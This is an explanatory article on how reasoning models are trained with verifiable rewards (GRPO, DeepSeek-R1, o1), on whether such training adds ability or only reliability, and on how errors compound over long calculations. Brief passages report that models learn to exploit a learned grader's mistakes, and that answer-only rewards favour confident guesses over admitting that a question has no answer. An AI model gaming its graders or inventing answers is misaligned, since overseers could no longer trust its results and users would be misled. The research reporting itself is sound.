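Standard models learn to write out steps by imitating text that people wrote. Developers of reasoning models add a stage in which the model writes its own solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to write solutions like those that reached correct answers. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It requires problems whose answers a program can check, but nobody has to write out how to solve them.

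### The training loop

DeepSeek trained R1 with a method known as group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which its researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the model writes a group of G solutions. A program gives each solution a reward r, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then compares each reward with the others in the group:

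$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A is the solution's advantage, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes every token in a solution more likely if the solution's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose 2 of 8 solutions are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right solution gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Other groups of eight work out as follows:

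| Right solutions out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. But when all eight solutions succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the reward. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out that the model therefore gets no signal from problems it can't yet solve, where it most needs new ideas.

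The full quantity that GRPO maximises also limits how far the model may move:

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{old}(o_i \mid q)}$$

π(o | q) is the probability that a model writes solution o in reply to question q, and ρ is the ratio of this probability under the current model to its value under the slightly older version that wrote the solution. Once ρ has moved in the favoured direction by more than ε, clipping removes any benefit from moving it further. The last term, weighted by β, penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy.

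PPO, an older method, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. This network is usually about as large as the model itself, so GRPO saves a lot of memory by using the group's average reward instead.

### What o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero gained

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the simplest documented case of training a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, alongside R1. DeepSeek started from a standard model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it no worked solutions. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, for a total of more than five million solutions.

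The rewards came from fixed rules. A program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code on test cases. The model also earned a reward for marking where its reasoning ended and its answer began. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to grade the reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit such a grader's mistakes during long training.

OpenAI has revealed much less about how it trained o1, though it has said that it used large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. Both companies reported results on AIME 2024. The right-hand column gives the score when the model answers each problem many times and submits its most common answer.

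| Model | One answer | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% (of 64) |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% (of 64) |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% (of 64) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, start of training | 15.6% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, end of training | 77.9% | 86.7% (of 16) |

(OpenAI's announcement lists GPT-4o's score as 12% in the main text and 9.3% in the appendix.) R1-Zero's result is more informative because it compares one model before and after training, whereas o1 and GPT-4o may differ in other ways.

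R1-Zero's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although the reward did not depend on length. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and solution length and accuracy both jumped. The old limit had evidently been cutting off some solutions that would have been correct.

The model also began to check its work and try other approaches. In one example, it had to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, then stopped and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It went back to the original equation and started again. Its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly at a certain point in training. OpenAI similarly reports that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try a different approach when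 the current one wasn't working.

DeepSeek presented this as a sign that reinforcement learning can produce new reasoning strategies by itself. But the behaviour probably existed before this training, which seems to have changed it from rare to common. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 2,048 solutions to the hardest AIME 2024 problems from models without this training, and found long, correct ones that included the same kind of reflection.

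R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore first trained the model on thousands of readable examples of reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected solutions and other kinds of text. It also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

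### More computation at answering time

Developers can improve a model's answers by using more computation during training or when the model answers. In the second case, they let the model write for longer or have it answer several times. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on AIME rose smoothly with both training computation and answering computation, but it plotted computation on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step along the axis multiplies the computation by the same factor.

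The table above shows how quickly the computation needed for higher scores grows. Taking the most common of 64 answers instead of a single one improved o1's score by about nine points, which averages about 1.5 points for each of the six doublings in the number of answers. With 1,000 answers per problem and a trained scoring function to choose among them, o1 reached 93%.

Voting works only if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one. GPT-4o rarely found the right answer, and voting over 64 attempts raised its score by only four points. A good way of checking answers helps much more. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants may submit 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points by choosing its 50 submissions carefully, against an estimated 156 with random choices. With 10,000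 submissions per problem, it scored 362 without having to choose, which was above the gold medal threshold. Running the contest's own tests showed which programs worked, but mathematicians usually don't have such tests.

Extra computation also helped more on some tasks than on others. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* reported modest scores for o1 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and contrasted them with the model's performance on AIME and in programming contests.

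Allowing longer solutions also stops helping once the model has room to finish. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested small reasoning models on physics problems with various token limits. With 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, the five main starting models finished 12% to 65% of their solutions. With 16,000, they finished 82% to 93%. But only 21% to 56% of the physics solutions they finished at that limit were right, and a higher limit can't correct a solution that has already ended with the wrong answer. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, the same models got 85% to 91% of their finished solutions right.

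### Whether training adds ability

A higher score can mean that a model solves new problems, or that it more often solves problems it could already solve now and then. Researchers try to separate these with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model writes n solutions to a problem and c of them are right, the usual estimate for that problem is

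$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k solutions drawn from the n are all wrong. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 0.01 and its pass@256 is about 0.92.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

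DeepSeek's researchers had already seen a hint of this in *DeepSeekMath*, where reinforcement learning improved the results of majority voting but not pass@k. Yue and colleagues tested it systematically on open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models (the same models before this training) overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

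The base models could already solve almost all the problems that the trained models solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes existing ability more reliable but doesn't create new ability. Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts k.

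*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for why training can lower pass@k at large k. It treats a model as a weighted mixture of strategies that it uses across many problems. Training multiplies the weights of strategies that earn rewards, and because the weights must add up to one, others shrink. Pass@k at large k depends almost entirely on the hardest problems, since the rest are nearly certain to be solved within k attempts. If one of those hard problems needs a strategy that has lost weight, pass@k drops.

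More recent measurements show the same crossing, but some are unconvincing. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Those pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop may reflect a single problem.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts a solution as a success if its final answer is right, even if the model reached it by luck. This becomes a serious problem when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time.

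Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a solution only if both its final answer and its reasoning were correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training, using a smaller reasoning model to judge each solution several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the stricter measure on AIME 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. The gap was widest on AIME 2025, which the base model can't have seen in training.

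The stricter measure made little difference on two easier sets, where the base model also soon found valid solutions. On a set with many physics problems, the trained model showed no improvement. Yue and colleagues had already checked for guessing by reading the solutions to AIME problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. They also saw the same crossing in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests. Guessing probably explains part of the base models' advantage at large k, especially on AIME, but not all of it.

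Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Let p be the share of solutions with valid reasoning, α the chance that valid reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. In a large group, the average advantages are

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for valid reasoning}, \qquad \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for flawed reasoning}$$

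where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If a quarter of the solutions are valid, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the averages are about +1.31 and −0.44. Valid reasoning gains as long as α is larger than β. When a model has a bad habit that happens to produce right answers, however, training can strengthen the habit. In their own training run, the model came to answer most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

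### Where the gains come from

Yang returned to pass@1, comparing 20 trained models with the reasoning models they had started from and dividing each gain into three parts. The first comes from finishing within the token limit more often, and the second from being right more often after finishing. The third, which Yang calls reach, comes from solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time.

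Where the starting model often ran out of tokens, training changed scores mostly by helping the model finish its answers within the limit. Finishing accounted for 82% of the change at limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and giving the starting models more tokens closed most of that gap. On the problems where training helped most at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models scored 80% when given 64,000 tokens. Where the starting models already had enough tokens, training mostly made them more reliable. Extending the range of problems they could solve never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets.

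Even that small figure may be too high. Yang examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up on further sampling or reading. On the other hand, all the starting models had already learned long reasoning before reinforcement learning began, mostly by distillation, so they had less left to discover than a base model without that training. The main physics set also contained only problems that a similar model could sometimes solve, which limits how much it could show training expanding the range of problems a model can solve, although Yang also checked 671 unfiltered problems.

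Another experiment shows that changing a few tokens can recover most of the accuracy gained in training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model with a version trained with GRPO. Training had raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then let the base model write the solutions, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they inserted the trained model's token. This happened at about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, alone recovered 35% of the gain.

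So the base model could write most of each successful solution by itself, but it would not usually have chosen the few borrowed tokens, which changed the rest of the solution. The solutions also became almost twice as long. Zhang and colleagues also tried a sampling method that, without any training, favours solutions to which the base model already assigns a high probability. It helped on easier problems but did not consistently improve results on AIME. Reinforcement learning therefore did more than strengthen the base model's existing tendencies, at least on hard problems. With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, which suggests that training had removed some useful variety along with the errors.

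### Longer training and new combinations

Most of these experiments used fairly short training runs, and longer ones might go further. A 2025 project called ProRL tested this. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the ProRL researchers claim that prolonged training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model doesn't solve even with extensive sampling. Wen and colleagues add that the ProRL researchers found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. Yang tested a later version, ProRL v2, on physics with a limit of 8,000 tokens, the same as in its training, and attributed its whole gain to finishing more often. That weakens the case that longer training produces new abilities, but the test can't rule them out elsewhere, because it used eight samples per problem and was mostly outside the mathematics the model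 trained on.

Artificial tasks give cleaner evidence because researchers can control what a model has learned beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model a set of functions that transform strings of characters. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that apply one function to the output of another. The model learned to solve combinations it had never seen, including chains of more than two functions. The skill carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Ordinary next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

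The result depended on the choice of training problems. In a blog post on the same work, Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model very good at single functions but didn't teach it to combine them. They also argue that the pass@k results of Yue and colleagues hold only for tasks on which the base model already does well given many attempts. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports their argument with another artificial task, in which a small model learns to rewrite strings of symbols. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

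In *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed when a problem needed two of them together. Their scores stayed near zero on problems that called for a new strategy. The failure to combine skills agrees with Yuan and colleagues' result for single functions. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills might not be enough for the combined tasks.

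*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' findings. Its models learned to solve short algebra problems, then trained on chains of three to five of them with reinforcement learning. Models that had earlier trained on worked examples of two-problem chains improved a great deal, while those that hadn't did not improve at all, even though they could solve each problem on its own.

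The zero advantages in the first table may explain the difference. A model that has never combined two steps might still solve a two-step problem occasionally, which gives GRPO a success to reinforce. With three to five steps, every attempt may fail, leaving GRPO nothing to reinforce. If so, reinforcement learning can build new abilities, but only after the model first succeeds by chance.

Cai and colleagues tried to supply that first success. They sampled 256 solutions to each training problem and used the results to pick 20 problems at the edge of the model's ability. They then trained the model on a teacher's solutions to those problems, ran ordinary GRPO, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models and three sets of problems, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas GRPO alone lowered it by half a point. Counting each model's failures separately,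 the base models left 538 problems unsolved within 256 attempts, and the trained models solved 226 of these.

The gains Cai and colleagues reported may partly reflect how often the models finished or formatted their answers properly. One of the five starting models, a reasoning model distilled from R1, scored only 15.2% at pass@1 on MATH-500, where Yang's much smaller distilled models got at least 85% of their finished solutions right. Yang also tried five ways of helping an 8-billion-parameter model with physics problems it almost never solved, and could not show that any of them worked better on new problems than plain reinforcement learning.

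Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The leading companies' models, whose use has since extended from AIME problems to research mathematics, had far larger training runs that outside researchers can't examine. For small models and ordinary training, the evidence strongly favours the view that training improves reliability rather than adding new abilities, but it doesn't show that this is true at every scale.

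### Long reasoning on easy questions

Rewarding only correct answers does little to encourage short solutions. Wen and colleagues point out that their formula still works if "long" and "short" replace "valid" and "flawed". When longer solutions are correct more often, as they usually are on hard problems, training favours them. The model can then produce long solutions even for questions that need no working.

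Easy questions do little to correct it. If the model gets all its attempts right, short and long alike, every advantage is zero. The original version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* also averages over the tokens of each solution, so each token in a wrong solution of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty that it would in a wrong solution of 1,000. That weakens the pressure against rambling. (The version in the R1 paper leaves this averaging out.)

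Some of the extra text is unnecessary. After Yang's own training run, the model used half as many words such as "wait" and "actually" per solution, and its accuracy on problems it finished both before and after training did not change. Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" and similar words into the base model's solutions by fixed rules, but the words alone didn't reproduce the benefit of the trained model's choices.

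A token limit changes the incentive, because an unfinished solution gets no reward. Yang found that models trained with a tight limit learned to fit their reasoning within it, while models trained with a generous limit learned to write more. Some of the models trained with a generous limit then finished less often than before, even within that limit.

### Questions that have no answer

The same reward creates a problem when a question is missing a fact or rests on a contradiction. Suppose the model writes in one of the six wrong solutions from the group of eight that it can't determine the answer. That solution gets a reward of 0 and an advantage of −0.58, the same as a confident wrong number. A guess at least has some chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes a similar argument about tests that give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

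If every training question has an answer, a model never earns a reward for declining to answer. Wen and colleagues studied a model whose training set contained only problems with whole-number answers, so it could succeed only by producing a whole number. Such training may well teach a model to give a whole number in response to any question, and to keep reasoning for a long time when none of its attempts work.

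The method does not require this. Developers can include questions with missing information and make "no answer" the correct response, which a program can check as easily as a number. In R1's final training stage, DeepSeek also used general requests, with rewards from a model that predicts which responses people prefer. Such rewards can favour an honest refusal over an invented answer.

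## How errors build up over long calculations

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and any of them can contain a mistake. In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" that a model's chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. His argument assumes that each token has some chance of being wrong and that the model never recovers from an error.

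### The formula for compounding errors

Let p be a model's step accuracy, the chance that it carries out a single step correctly. If p never changes and no mistake is ever repaired, the chance of completing t steps correctly is p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this to calculate the horizon length H, the number of steps a model can complete without error at a chosen success rate s. Setting p^H equal to s and taking logarithms gives

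$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step calculation without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, so removing nine tenths of the errors lets it complete calculations ten times as long at the same success rate.

Long multiplication, for example, requires 9 × 9 = 81 single-digit multiplications for two nine-digit numbers and 400 for two 20-digit numbers.

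| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | All 81 digit products right | All 400 digit products right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 0.02% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 69 steps | 44% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 92% | 67% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 99% | 96% |

The model also has to add up the digit products, so its real chances would be somewhat lower.

Sinha and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion from the formula than LeCun did. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes much longer tasks possible, even though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps. The length of tasks that models can complete can therefore keep growing exponentially, as METR has found for software tasks, even while gains in step accuracy shrink.

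### Why real errors don't follow the formula

The formula treats every step as equally risky. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that only some tokens matter for the result, and gives these key tokens their own error rate:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{m}\,(1-e_{\text{other}})^{n-m}$$

If every token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 1,000 tokens would be entirely correct 0.004% of the time. If only 50 key tokens carry that risk and the rest are always right, the figure is about 60%. This explains how models can write long, coherent texts, but the chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of key tokens. Limiting the risk to key tokens also helps less with long multiplication, where a large share of the tokens are digits that have to be right.

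Steps of the same kind can differ in difficulty too. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) looked for the smallest problem that a model gets wrong when it answers directly. GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126, but gave 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. Qwen 2.5 32B and 72B both got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but the 32B model's errors began at 34 × 29, while the 72B model made none with numbers up to 42. If a longer calculation includes a product that the model gets wrong, the model may make the same mistake every time, however high its average accuracy.

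The formula also rules out self-correction, which DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned in training. Self-correction should make long solutions more reliable than p^t implies.

Errors that make further errors more likely have the opposite effect. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) found an early sign of this in the last digit of a product, which depends only on the last digits of the two factors. The two models it tested often got this digit wrong after writing the earlier digits themselves, but did better when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits. The paper suggests that once a model has written something wrong, it may continue in the same way.

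### A running sum with the plan supplied

A model can fail at a long task because it chose a bad plan, lacked necessary knowledge, or carried out a good plan badly. Sinha and colleagues isolated the third cause by putting the plan and the knowledge in the prompt. They assigned each of 100 common five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. In each turn of a conversation, the model received one word and had to reply with the new running total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the total after both words is 57.

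The first tests used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out steps. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, that chance would not have fallen to 50% until about turn 69.

The models were almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy fell slowly when they were given the values and only had to keep a running total, and much faster when they also had to look up the values.

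Step accuracy also declined as the conversation went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right value to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake did not automatically make later turns count as wrong. Two possible causes of the decline were the growing length of the text and the growing number of the model's own errors in it.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models did worse than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2,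 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors. The researchers suspect that self-conditioning comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation, since a list of wrong answers is likely to continue with another wrong answer.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce a correct answer rather than a likely continuation. But the test also removed earlier reasoning from the conversation, and the models' new reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, so they may have ignored the errors. Limiting the history to the most recent turns also helped a standard model, which supports the second explanation.

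Gemma 3 models prompted to write a chain of thought still did worse when the conversation history contained errors. Asking the Gemma models to recheck their previous total helped at first, but the extra text filled the context window sooner. Rechecking barely improved the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made new arithmetic errors in the process.

### How many steps fit into one answer

In another test, the models received the whole list of words at once and had to give only the final sum. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list that each model could add with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, none of the standard models they tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, managed more than six words. The leading reasoning models of 2025 did far better:

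| Model | Steps in one answer at 80% accuracy | Step errors implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column uses p = 0.8^(1/t), which assumes that step accuracy is constant and errors are never corrected. Under those assumptions, GPT-5's horizon at a 50% success rate would be nearly 6,800 steps. The figures are approximate because cost limited the researchers to 20 to 50 examples for each leading model.

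A list of numbers is also an easy case, because a model can add them in any order or in groups. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 2 × 2 matrices (tables of numbers), whose product depends on the order in which they are multiplied. Without written reasoning, even the largest models could not multiply two matrices. Written reasoning again considerably increased the number of steps the models could complete.

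The running sum is far simpler than most real work, so a good score on it doesn't show that a model can finish a long project. The researchers also looked for self-conditioning in records of failed attempts at three more realistic tests, in which models shop online, search for information or act in a simulated household. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled it, depending on the test, but deciding what counts as a repeated mistake is subjective.

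### Long multiplication with written steps

Long multiplication combines many digit products with carries and additions, so it tests whether a model can do each step and keep track of them all. Yuntian Deng, the computer scientist who developed implicit chain of thought, told the University of Waterloo that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit numbers, while o1 began to struggle beyond nine digits. If o1 used the school method, multiplying two nine-digit numbers took 81 digit products, compared with 16 for two four-digit numbers.

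*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) had R1 multiply 40 pairs of numbers of each length, with six attempts at each pair. R1 was always right up to six digits by six, had mixed results from seven to eleven digits, and almost always failed beyond twelve. Accuracy fell much faster than the p^t formula predicts. If R1 had been right 99% of the time on six-digit numbers, which need 36 digit products, the formula would predict about 95% for 13-digit numbers, which need 169. R1's step accuracy must have fallen as the numbers grew, unless it stopped the longer calculations early or reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

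For the medium-sized numbers, accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning up to a point and then fell. In the longest solutions, R1 might keep trying an approach that didn't work, or it might find the right answer, wrongly reject it while checking, and give a different one. So checking can introduce errors as well as remove them. These comparisons don't show that longer reasoning causes failure, though, because a model usually writes more when its approach isn't working.

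Newer models have moved well past these limits. In *LLM Mental Math*, a developer posting as sanand0 (2025) gave 67 models seven multiplication problems, five times each, and found in May 2025 that none could multiply 987,654,321 by 123,456,789. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. The test was informal, and the May 2025 result is doubtful because the grading program had rounded the correct product and may have marked right answers wrong. The developer did not rerun the older models.

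*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) provides much better evidence. The test had 220 problems, chosen in advance, with 20 at each length. They were products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits and sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every product right. A model that made one uncorrected error per 1,000 single-digit multiplications would have had about one chance in 3,000 of getting all 20 products of 20-digit numbers right.

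Smaller and open models did worse. Five open models solved between 149 and 199 problems, and most of their failures came from using up their 32,768 tokens on long sums and products. Qwen3.5 27B solved 121. Qwen3.5 0.8B solved 23 when answering directly but only 3 with a chain of thought. Small models in 2022 also did worse when they wrote out steps.

The three leading models made all their errors on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. The number of steps can't fully explain this, because a 300-digit sum has fewer columns than a 20-digit multiplication has digit products. A more likely cause is difficulty finding the corresponding digits in two very long numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) supports this. It tested slightly older models on sums of up to 100 digits, with a prompt that told them to write only the answer. Most already made some errors at 20 digits. Mistakes in carrying or lining up digits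 accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong sums looked just like its right ones, and the model had finished each of them well within its token limit. A user who needs to be sure a sum is right therefore has to add a check.

### Voting on every step

One remedy is to repeat each step and choose the answer by vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this on the Tower of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The puzzle also figured in a 2025 dispute about whether reasoning models really reason. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

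The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small standard model, and made a separate call for each move. Each call received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. *LEAD* (2026), which uses the same puzzle as a test, calls this atomic decomposition. This method prevents self-conditioning, because no call receives the history of earlier answers. But a wrong position would still pass to the next call, so every step has to be right.

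For each step, the system kept asking until one answer had k more votes than any other. Suppose that a single answer is right with probability p, and that all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. Every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins. The mirror image has k more wrong votes and k fewer right ones, so its probability is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as large. The chances of a correct step and of t correct steps are therefore

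$$P_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}, \qquad P_{\text{task}} = \left(P_{\text{step}}\right)^{t}$$

For the 1,048,575 moves of the puzzle, this gives:

| Lead required (k) | Whole task right, step accuracy 99% | Whole task right, step accuracy 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 2 | almost 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

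The lead in votes that a task requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting remains practical for very long tasks. With a required lead of three votes (k = 3), the system completed the puzzle without error.

The formula assumes that the votes are independent and that the right answer is more likely than the wrong one at every step. If a wrong answer is the most likely one at even one step, adding votes makes it more likely to win. GPT-5.2's error on 127 × 82 could be such a case. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full run, however, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

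The system reduced such shared errors by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since both are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. When the researchers instead repaired badly formatted answers and allowed long ones, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than would be expected if the errors were independent.

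Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped very little on the running sum. In each turn, they sampled several direct answers from Gemma 3 12B, using as many tokens in total as a chain of thought would, and chose the most common answer. With two words per turn, the model usually failed without written steps, so the most common answer was probably wrong. The sampled answers also relied on the same history, including any errors in it. Voting seems to work only when the model can already do each step reliably and earlier mistakes can't affect the new answers.

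The model was also given the strategy in the Tower of Hanoi run, so the result doesn't show that a model could have divided the task into steps by itself. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early experiments in which models decide how to split up problems, including long multiplication.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) tests repeated sampling on a different chain of exact steps. The task was to compute MD5, a function that reduces a file to a short fingerprint, through 196 interdependent tool calls. At a step accuracy of 99%, the p^t formula gives a 14% chance of completing all 196 steps. The system sampled each elementary calculation several times to make the arithmetic reliable, and the paper presents its result as evidence against the limit the formula implies.

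### Checking and retrying

A system can also check each result and try again if it fails the check. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, calculated how reliable this is. Let ρ be the chance that the check rejects an attempt, R the number of attempts allowed at each step, and α the share of accepted results that are wrong. The chance of completing N steps correctly is then at least

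$$\left[(1-\rho^{R})(1-\alpha)\right]^{N}$$

In one example, the check rejects half of all attempts, a step may have up to 12 attempts, and one accepted result in 5,000 is wrong. A task of 100 steps then succeeds more than 95.6% of the time, with fewer than 200 attempts on average. Allowing more attempts makes the system less likely to get stuck, but only a better check or a better model reduces the share of accepted results that are wrong.

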